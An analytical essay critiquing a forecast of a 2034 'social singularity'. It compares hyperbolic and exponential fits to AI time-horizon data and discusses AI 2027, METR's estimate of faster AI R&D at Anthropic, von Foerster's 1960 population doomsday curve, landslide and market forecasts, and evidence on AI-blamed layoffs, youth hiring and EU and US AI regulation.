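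When gjm fitted the exponential to the raw horizons as well, its total error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, lower than the q = 2 hyperbola's 0.209 (gjm's first comment gave 0.141 for the hyperbola, which is still higher than 0.107). The exponential also fit better when gjm fitted both curves to the logs. Valentin2026 checked the result, replied "you are completely right" and put a correction at the top of the post.

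The original results showed a hint of this. The fit kept improving as *q* rose and the hyperbola became more like an exponential. Pedersen had the same problem when his shared pole drifted towards infinity because his hyperbolas were approximating straight lines.

The table compares the predictions of gjm's exponential and Valentin2026's hyperbolas with METR's 50% horizons for later models, all in hours. The exponential passes one hour on February 27, 2025 and doubles every four and a half months. Valentin2026 gave the time between a one-month horizon and each hyperbola's pole, which is enough to reconstruct the curves if a month of work is 167 hours.

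| Model | METR | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hyperbola, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 | 5.6 | 21 | 10 |
| Longest reported by November 20, 2026 | about 40 | 24 | none since May 6 | none since November 15 |

For about six months, the q = 3 hyperbola predicted new models better than the exponential that had beaten it. Then its predictions quickly became far too high, passing 40 hours in May and 500 hours by early September, and heading to infinity in November. The exponential's predictions were too low throughout, but by November they were off by less than a factor of two.

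So gjm was right that the data gave no reason to expect a pole, and Valentin2026 correctly suspected that growth would speed up. Hardly anyone could have known in February 2026 which of the three predictions was right, because the interval for Opus 4.6 contained all of them. gjm had also warned that a double exponential and an S-curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as the exponential but implied very different futures.

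### The curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use a curve with a pole is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timelines model estimates when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One option in the model is a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

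If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 4.05 months and the third 3.65. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. This curve is a hyperbola in the same family as Pedersen's but much gentler, with an *r* of about 1.15 instead of 2.

Early on, such a gentle superexponential curve is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential. The model starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ten months later, the superexponential curve gives 78 minutes, and an exponential with the same first doubling gives 70. After three years, the superexponential gives about 9,900 hours and the exponential about 64. METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour in February 2026, ten months after the scenario came out, which is compatible with either curve.

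The forecast drew a long critique from titotal, a computational physicist. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes it at length and answers many of its points. titotal mainly objects that the date of the pole depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. Even if the curve started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would still pass every possible threshold within 45 months. The forecasters had offered little evidence for the 10% but treated it as exactly known.

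To show how much the choice of curve matters, titotal fitted METR's data with a second superexponential formula with the same number of parameters. The two fits looked almost the same, but one gave an infinite horizon in 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the "AI 2027" curve had not come from the model.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed that the graph didn't represent the model, and he agreed to drop an argument about companies releasing models sooner after training because it pointed towards slower progress. His updated model treats the 10% as uncertain. He and titotal still disagreed about method. The graph had already misled people. When tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter called this strong evidence against the model because the graph showed four hours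 by the end of the year.

Mowshowitz defends the idea that each doubling of task length is easier than the last. He argues that someone who can keep a project on course for a year has solved most of the problems of a ten-year project, and that an AI that can recover from its own errors might continue almost indefinitely. That is plausible for very long tasks, but in Fithian's analysis, each doubling beyond 30 minutes still adds about the same amount of difficulty.

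The model's second source of acceleration is AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters applied it to every curve, including the one they called exponential. Evidence from 2026 supports this effect much better than the idea that doublings get easier.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Part of that evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so the index can rely on harder tests when an exam like MMLU no longer distinguishes between models. Analysts who convert ECI scores into time horizons assume that each extra point multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If so, a straight line on the index would mean that the horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially, and a steeper line would mean that it doubles faster.

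The line has become steeper on Anthropic's version of the index. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on unreleased models.

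Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models are included, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

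METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump in the spring, with no change of pace before or after it.

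METR's shorter evaluations show a similar shift. In June, METR found Mythos 5 roughly on trend. In the autumn, it judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

These findings contradict Pedersen's "constant rate" more directly than the time horizons do. They also support the loop he describes, in which better AI helps build better AI. They don't indicate a pole, because a single doubling of speed could be a one-off change or the start of continuing acceleration. A pole would require the speed to keep rising and, as Ord showed, the rounds of improvement to keep getting shorter.

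Total growth can also speed up because the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of the total. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. As Anthropic's share rose, total growth sped up, and this didn't require either company to grow faster than before. Combined growth of this kind approaches but never exceeds ten times a year, so it has no pole.

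### Work without an answer key

Nearly all of these measures use tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

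Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Converting index scores into METR's terms gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work, and 177 times the estimate from Google's. When the same models are compared, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks imply.

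The 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap. If a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible or badly described, no model can reach 80%.

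## What became of earlier forecasts made with the same curve?

In 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that the population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The curve matched the actual population well for more than thirty years before it failed. Population and the world economy are also falling short of later forecasts of the same kind. Geologists have had more success using such curves to anticipate landslides and eruptions, where they have known physics and many past cases to work from.

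### Doomsday on a birthday

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their forecast in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ to them by least squares. The best fit had *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and a pole, t₀, at 2026.87. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

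Because *k* is so close to 1, this formula is nearly the same as Pedersen's without the baseline. Pedersen assumed that growth depends on the square of size, while von Foerster and his colleagues estimated the exponent from data and got almost the same result.

They also suggested a reason for the feedback. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, so growth slows as their numbers rise. But people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a large enough population might act like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and faster growth. This mechanism is more relevant than Pedersen's because it concerns the same quantity as the data.

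The exact day was a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen also noted that the small print gave an error of 5.5 years either way, so any day from spring 2021 to spring 2032 would have been about as well supported. The forecast fails even at the late end of that range. If the curve reached infinity in 2032 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, there should already be more than 30 billion people.

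"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also applied the formula playfully to the past. It calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Time magazine reported von Foerster's forecast when it came out and credited him with "earnest and scholarly equations". Some of the newsletters and aggregators that summarised Pedersen's post also took his joke seriously.

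### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

Rounded, the formula is N = 1.8 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t). It gives a population of 6.7 billion for 2000 (180 billion divided by 26.87) and 26 billion for 2020 (180 billion divided by 6.87). The annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2026.87. The table compares the formula's populations and growth rates with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
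|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 7.9 | 15% | 1.0% |
| November 13, 2026 | no value | 8.3 | no value | 0.8% |

For decades, the formula's main error was that it predicted too few people. In the 1960s and 1970s it still did better than conventional demographic forecasts, which kept underestimating growth, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby keeps a list of follow-up papers that includes "Is Doomsday on Target?", from 1975, and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987. Population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper and its predicted doomsday, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is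 it Really Coming?* The rounded formula overtook the real population in about 1996.

Accounts of when the forecast failed differ by two decades or more. TechSpot says it tracked population closely until the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics tutorial, puts the turning point around 2000.

The table explains most of the disagreement. Percentage growth peaked in the late 1960s and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. But the population was 16% above the curve in 1970, so it stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century. The forecast's assumption about growth had therefore failed about twenty years before the totals fell below the curve.

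The doubling times show the same thing. According to TechSpot, the population reached 1 billion around 1800, 2 billion in 1925 and 4 billion in 1975. The first doubling took 125 years and the second took 50, so growth was faster than exponential. On von Foerster's curve, the next doubling should have taken 26 years, but it took 47, almost as long as the one before. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025, the formula implied a population doubling every six months.

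The growth rate of the paper count is a better test of Pedersen's forecast than the total, even though yearly rates are noisier. If the growth rate had already stopped rising, a total that stayed on his curve until 2030 would be weak support for the forecast.

### Why people didn't squeeze each other to death

Von Foerster and his colleagues were right about food. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

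Growth slowed because people had fewer children. By the 1980s, fertility in developed countries had fallen below replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself, and it was falling quickly in much of the developing world. The 1960 formula could not represent this because it made growth depend only on population size, so more people always meant faster growth.

A paper from August 2026 by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author suggests that global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026, the year of the predicted doomsday. Their model projects that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, as reported in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). In 2024, the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

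The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that faster-than-exponential growth could explain the broad pattern of population over a million years. TechSpot reports that adding figures up to 2023 weakens the link between a larger population and faster growth. The recent figures cover a tiny part of that history, but they strongly affect the result because they include all the largest populations.

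The early population figures are unreliable for a different reason. Nobody took a census of the whole Roman world, let alone of the Stone Age, so researchers infer ancient populations from sparse archaeological evidence and from assumptions about technology and land use. A smooth curve through those numbers partly reproduces the assumptions. Pedersen's counts of papers are much better data, whatever their other flaws.

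### Did the authors expect to be right?

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a fair criticism of the formula, but the last part of the paper is about having fewer children. The authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to roughly halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. The suggestions they mentioned included taxes on large families and space travel, with the drawback that nobody who left could be allowed back.

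The global birth rate did fall to roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk, and Fernández-Villaverde's paper estimates that it is now about 2.2 children per woman or fewer. Couples mostly chose to have fewer children without any worldwide mechanism, although some governments, above all China's, used force. The 1960 paper deserves little credit for the decline, since population growth began to slow within a decade of its publication.

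The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed von Foerster's forecast in *Science* in autumn 2026, in an essay called "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits the essay with recovering the model's originality, successes and final failure, but thinks it misses the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a pattern of growth will stay the same, and to push people to act before the planet's limits forced a change.

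Rocha is right that the authors didn't expect an infinite population. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and the authors proposed a remedy, which suggests they thought the outcome was avoidable. Rocha also says they expected social, biological or ecological limits to produce the control mechanism. But they wrote that people would have to set it up deliberately and that doing so would be "extraordinarily difficult".

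The distinction affects what Pedersen could claim about his own date. A forecaster who names a doomsday in order to prevent it can count its failure to arrive as a success, so no outcome would show that the curve was wrong. Von Foerster's hyperbola did not fit population after about 1970, whether or not he believed in it.

### A peak where the pole was

Yakovenko fitted the curve again with data up to 2023. From 1700 to 2000 the population grew hyperbolically, with a pole in 2030, about three years after von Foerster's, so the 1960 result wasn't a fluke of poor data. But the hyperbola fits only those three centuries. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, with a pole in the year 3130.

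On today's estimates, someone fitting the curve to the data available in Elizabeth I's time would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, because the Industrial Revolution was still to come. Yakovenko attributes the change in the pace of population growth to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population, which suggests that more people burned more fuel and more fuel supported more people. Extrapolating the curve to a pole, the date at which it becomes infinite, assumes that no such change will happen again, in either direction.

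After 2000 the population fell below the hyperbola, and Yakovenko replaced the pole with a peak. The new formula is

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²).

The term τ makes little difference far from t_s, where the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, but near t_s it keeps the denominator above zero. With t_s = 2030 and τ = 32 years, the population reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines.

Yakovenko explains the rounding by arguing that a population can't transform itself much faster than people live and die. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and eventually less than a human lifetime. Ord's minimum length for a round of AI improvement would cut off a runaway in much the same way.

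The forecast already looks too low. The formula gives about 8.17 billion for 2026 and peaks at 8.23 billion, which the real population has probably passed. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference is too small to change this conclusion. The curve also puts the slowdown too late. Its growth rate peaks in 1998 at about 1.6% a year, whereas the real rate peaked three decades earlier at more than 2%. As with the 1960 forecast, the curve's close fit to the population totals makes its poor fit to the growth rate easy to miss.

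The formula's predictions for the years after the peak are harder to believe. The curve is symmetrical around 2030, so it falls as fast as it rose and reaches 5.8 billion by 2062, the same as in 1998, which would mean losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years. The decline comes from the shape Yakovenko chose for the rounding, not from anything about births and deaths. He concedes that the peak could come a decade or two later, which would bring it close to Fernández-Villaverde's date.

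Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, modified the same hyperbola so that the yearly increase in population peaks at the date of the pole and the population then levels off instead of falling. In 1996 he expected that peak around 2007. He later moved it to 2000, by which time the increase had already begun to fall. Yakovenko rejects this version because the reciprocals of the population data point to 2030, not 2000 or 2007.

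Two physicists started from the same hyperbola, but one forecast a population that shrinks by nearly a third within decades and the other forecast a population that levels off. The part of the curve they agreed on did not determine which would happen. Pedersen describes his pole as a marker of a phase transition, but even if he is right, the curve contains no information about what comes after the transition.

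### The singularity of 2052

In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette applied the idea more widely, to world population, economic output and stock-market indices, and concluded that all were compatible with a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an abrupt change of regime then, since neither population nor money can become infinite. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the transition had already begun.

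According to Yakovenko, the exponent that best fits the population data is 0.88 for a pole in 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050, so a small change in the exponent moves the pole by twenty years. *End of the world in 2026?* also suggests trying a pole around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which still looks reasonable by eye. Given this range, von Foerster's margin of error of 5.5 years seems far too small.

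The curve that gives the 2052 date can already be tested. On any curve of this family, the percentage growth rate equals the exponent divided by the number of years left. There were 52 years left in 2000 and 26 in 2026, so the growth rate should have doubled, whatever the exponent. Population growth instead fell from 1.3% to 0.8% a year. World economic growth has stayed at around 3%, with large swings from year to year.

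That is a poor result for both series. Johansen and Sornette could reply that they predicted a rounded transition and that it is under way, which would be a reasonable reply for population. For the economy, it is hard to say what growth in the coming decades would count against them, because rapid growth could be read as the approach to a singularity and slow growth as the rounding.

### Landslides, eruptions and crashes

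Geologists use the same mathematics on a scale of hours to weeks. When rock is close to breaking, small cracks weaken it and make it easier for more to form, so the ground moves faster and faster. In 1988 the geologist Barry Voight proposed that the acceleration is proportional to a power of the speed, and the power is often close to 2. This is the growth equation with ground speed in place of population size.

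Geologists use the reciprocal plot in what they call the failure forecast method. Suppose a slope creeps at 5 millimetres a day and, six days later, at 10. The reciprocals are 0.2 and 0.1, so the line through them reaches zero after another six days, which is when the slope should fail. The rock breaks long before the speed becomes infinite. For volcanoes, the number of small earthquakes per day can replace the slope's speed.

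Geologists at Mount St. Helens predicted 13 eruptions between June 1980 and December 1982, mostly from a few hours to three weeks ahead. They did this before Voight published his equation, by watching the ground swell and the earthquakes become more frequent. The volcano was a favourable case because its eruptions kept following a similar pattern and the geologists had instruments all over it.

Forecasts for a single slope are less exact. In May 2023 Swiss officials evacuated the village of Brienz because they expected the mountainside above it to collapse within 7 to 24 days. It collapsed after 37 days, on the night of June 15, and the rock stopped just short of the houses. The forecast was off by about two weeks, but the warning was still useful because the villagers only needed to be away when the rock fell.

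The method has statistical problems as well. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested it in 2011 on simulated data, laboratory experiments and volcano records, and found its forecasts biased and imprecise. Fitting a straight line to reciprocals assumes even scatter around the line, which earthquake counts don't have. A model that allowed for this came closer to the true time of failure. Most published successes are also retrospective, which makes the method look better than it is. Researchers start from events that happened, and so leave out the many volcanoes that become restless and then quieten down without erupting.

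Sornette and his colleagues applied a related curve to financial markets. Investors in a bubble copy one another, so rising prices attract buyers who push prices up faster. In their formula, the price stays finite at the critical date, but its rate of increase goes to infinity. That date is when the bubble is most likely to end, either in a crash or by fading.

In the Chinese bubble of 2015, the Shanghai index peaked on June 12 and then lost about 30% in under four weeks. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette's scan gave two dates, June 18 and early July, which were six days and about three weeks late. That is fairly accurate for a market, but the analysis came out the following year, when the crash was already known.

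David Brée and Nathan Lael Joseph tested the approach on 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. In only seven cases, the fitted curve had the features that Johansen and Sornette had said a bubble should have. The count starts from known crashes, so it leaves out false alarms, and an investor would also need to know how often those occurred. Brée and Joseph also rejected the proposed explanation of why the formula should work.

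Forecasts made with this curve work best for rock, where the mechanism is well understood and laboratories can break samples under controlled conditions. They are less dependable for markets, which have a plausible mechanism and many past crashes, but also traders who may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Pedersen's paper count has no mechanism that leads to a pole, and no such count has reached one before. Because a social singularity has never happened, nobody can check how far past forecasts of one missed and allow for that error, as geologists can with rock.

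## Is the "social singularity" already under way?

AI is already changing some of the things Pedersen lists, most clearly the hiring of young people. But hardly any of his evidence shows a change that is speeding up, and none of it shows that people are losing the ability to make collective decisions about machines.

Pedersen argues that the disruption "starts as soon as the trajectory becomes legible", whatever level of ability machines have reached. Bank runs work this way. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the bank then fails even if its loans were sound. Similarly, a company that expects AI to do its accounts in two years may stop hiring accountants today. If enough people act on such expectations, society feels the effects years before the technology arrives.

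That is a sensible idea, but it fits badly with the countdown. Pedersen says the social singularity is already "front-running the technical one", but he also says the 2034 date marks the social singularity, when people can no longer decide coherently. If the breakdown is happening in 2026, it is unclear what is left to happen in 2034.

Pedersen cites evidence from jobs, law, markets, public mood, research and politics that the social singularity is already under way. This evidence supports his argument only if it shows that something is getting worse at an increasing rate and that AI is the cause, so high numbers alone aren't enough.

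### Layoffs blamed on AI

Pedersen writes that employers announced 1.1 million US layoffs in 2025, the sixth time since 1993 that the figure had passed that level, and that they cited AI for over 55,000 of them. The numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts announced cuts. The "sixth time" comes from the firm's *Challenger Report* for November 2025, which compares only the first eleven months of each year. Its *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) gives a final total of 1,206,374 for 2025. By full-year totals, 2025 was the seventh year since 1993 to pass 1.1 million, and employers cited AI for 54,836 of the cuts, slightly fewer than Pedersen says.

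A bigger problem than these small errors is that AI accounted for only 4.5% of the total. The leading cause was DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, with 293,753 cuts, more than five times as many as AI. Press coverage also obscured this. The headline of *The 'forever layoffs' era hits a recession trigger* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025) described "corporates" sacking 1.1 million workers, although more than a quarter of the cuts were in government.

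Employers cited AI as a reason for job cuts much more often in 2026. The table combines the Challenger reports, including the *Challenger Report* for November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026), with AI figures from *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Period | Announced US job cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
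|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | 1,483,035 | 16,989 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Job cuts blamed on AI have grown quickly, but their growth rate has fallen, whereas on a hyperbola it would have to keep rising. The 2025 total was at least 3.2 times the 2024 total, since 2023 and 2024 together had only 16,989 cuts. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 2.6 times the total for the same months of 2025.

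The monthly figures also vary widely. May and November accounted for 42% of the AI cuts in 2026, and in October employers hardly mentioned AI. One reason is that a company can announce several years of cuts at once. Blumenfeld reports, for example, that Procter & Gamble said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The November figures do give Pedersen some support, because most of the companies blaming AI were outside the technology industry, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

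The reasons employers give for layoffs aren't very reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* reports suspicions of "AI-washing", in which a struggling company presents ordinary cost-cutting as a move into AI to appeal to investors. The research firm Forrester found that companies announcing AI layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to do the work. The count also misses a lot because, as Lichtenberg points out, it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink when nobody replaces the people who leave.

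Pedersen says the labour market "isn't adjusting so much as snapping", but total announced job cuts fell by 41% in 2026. US hiring was weak in November, though most people who wanted a job still had one. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

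### Cutting jobs for what AI might do

Pedersen writes that companies are cutting jobs "based on AI's potential, not its performance". He takes this from a December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives worldwide, and the survey supports him. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 600 of the executives had made layoffs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, and 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they had already put to work. The 2% figure excludes smaller layoffs, so the gap between the two groups is probably smaller than it looks.

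The effect looks much smaller in other surveys. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their business's headcount over the next year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap with the Harvard survey, because a company can lay off its copywriters in anticipation of AI, hire engineers, and end the year the same size.

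In the same McKinsey survey, the share expecting cuts over the following year rose to 39%, even though businesses had just overestimated AI's effect on their headcount by more than a factor of two. Pedersen could fairly cite this as evidence that expectations of AI's effects exceed the effects so far. But most of the expected cuts didn't happen, so the expectation did less damage than it would have to for his argument to hold.

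Finance chiefs expected AI to cause more job losses than employers have announced, but still few overall. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a survey by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, in which 44% of firms planned some AI-related cuts. Scaled up to the whole economy, their plans came to about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of the total. That is about nine times the small number of cuts blamed on AI in 2025.

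Expectations about AI can also lead companies to cut jobs to free up money. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the layoffs, said in April that the money for some jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will put more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital spending in 2026. Most of that spending is based on what companies expect AI to do later, so jobs cut to pay for it are anticipatory in Pedersen's sense.

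The same bet creates jobs elsewhere. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. They also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. You can't subtract one figure from the other, because the first is an estimate of temporary work and the second leaves out people whom companies didn't hire. But Pedersen counts only the jobs that expectations destroy, and a fair account would also include the jobs they create.

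### The people who weren't hired

Pedersen would have had a stronger case if he had looked at hiring instead of layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month, using records from the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

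Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the rest. There is no such gap among experienced workers. Most of the difference comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not firing more of them, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to help with them.

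This is a serious change for the young people affected, and it could easily be an early sign of something larger, but it isn't accelerating so far. The gap grew from nothing to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or almost half a percentage point a month. It then grew to 19% over eleven months, which is slightly slower. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that the gap has "widened steadily" and that they don't know whether it will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

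They also don't claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP records do. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher borrowing costs are an unlikely explanation. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

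Evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts have ended as well, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as would be expected without it.

The Canadian evidence is more mixed. The Bank of Canada finds that people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work but have been no more likely to lose it. A Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. A later study by the agency, reported by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth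 hiring decline* (2026), found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline.

If companies are quietly hiring fewer beginners, a count of announced layoffs won't show it. That slowdown would also differ from the snapping labor market Pedersen describes, which would push out people who already have jobs. So far, those people have mostly kept them.

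### Do the laws arrive too late?

Pedersen's strongest example is legal. In February 2026 he wrote that the European Union had already delayed the high-risk rules in its AI Act, which cover AI in areas such as hiring and credit. The delay was only a proposal then, but it later became law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

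The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The Act's first high-risk duties will take effect more than six and a half years after that proposal. At the latest pace METR has measured, models' time horizons would grow about twentyfold during the 16 months added to the first deadline. Pedersen jokes that by the time legislation catches up to GPT-4, "we're on GPT-7", and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by December.

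The same amendment also shows the EU moving faster. It banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. The ban deals with a problem that was current in 2026, whereas Pedersen says that the laws being written today deal with the problems of 2023. A legislature can evidently act within months when the harm is obvious and few people defend it, but take years when a rule affects thousands of ordinary businesses.

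His American examples mostly show disagreement over AI policy. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI because he opposed his predecessor's policy, and the states that wrote their own rules wanted stricter ones than Washington did. People can disagree about AI, as they do about taxes, and still be able to make decisions about it.

Later in 2026 the US government moved fast enough to undermine the claim that institutions can't keep up. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their launch. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

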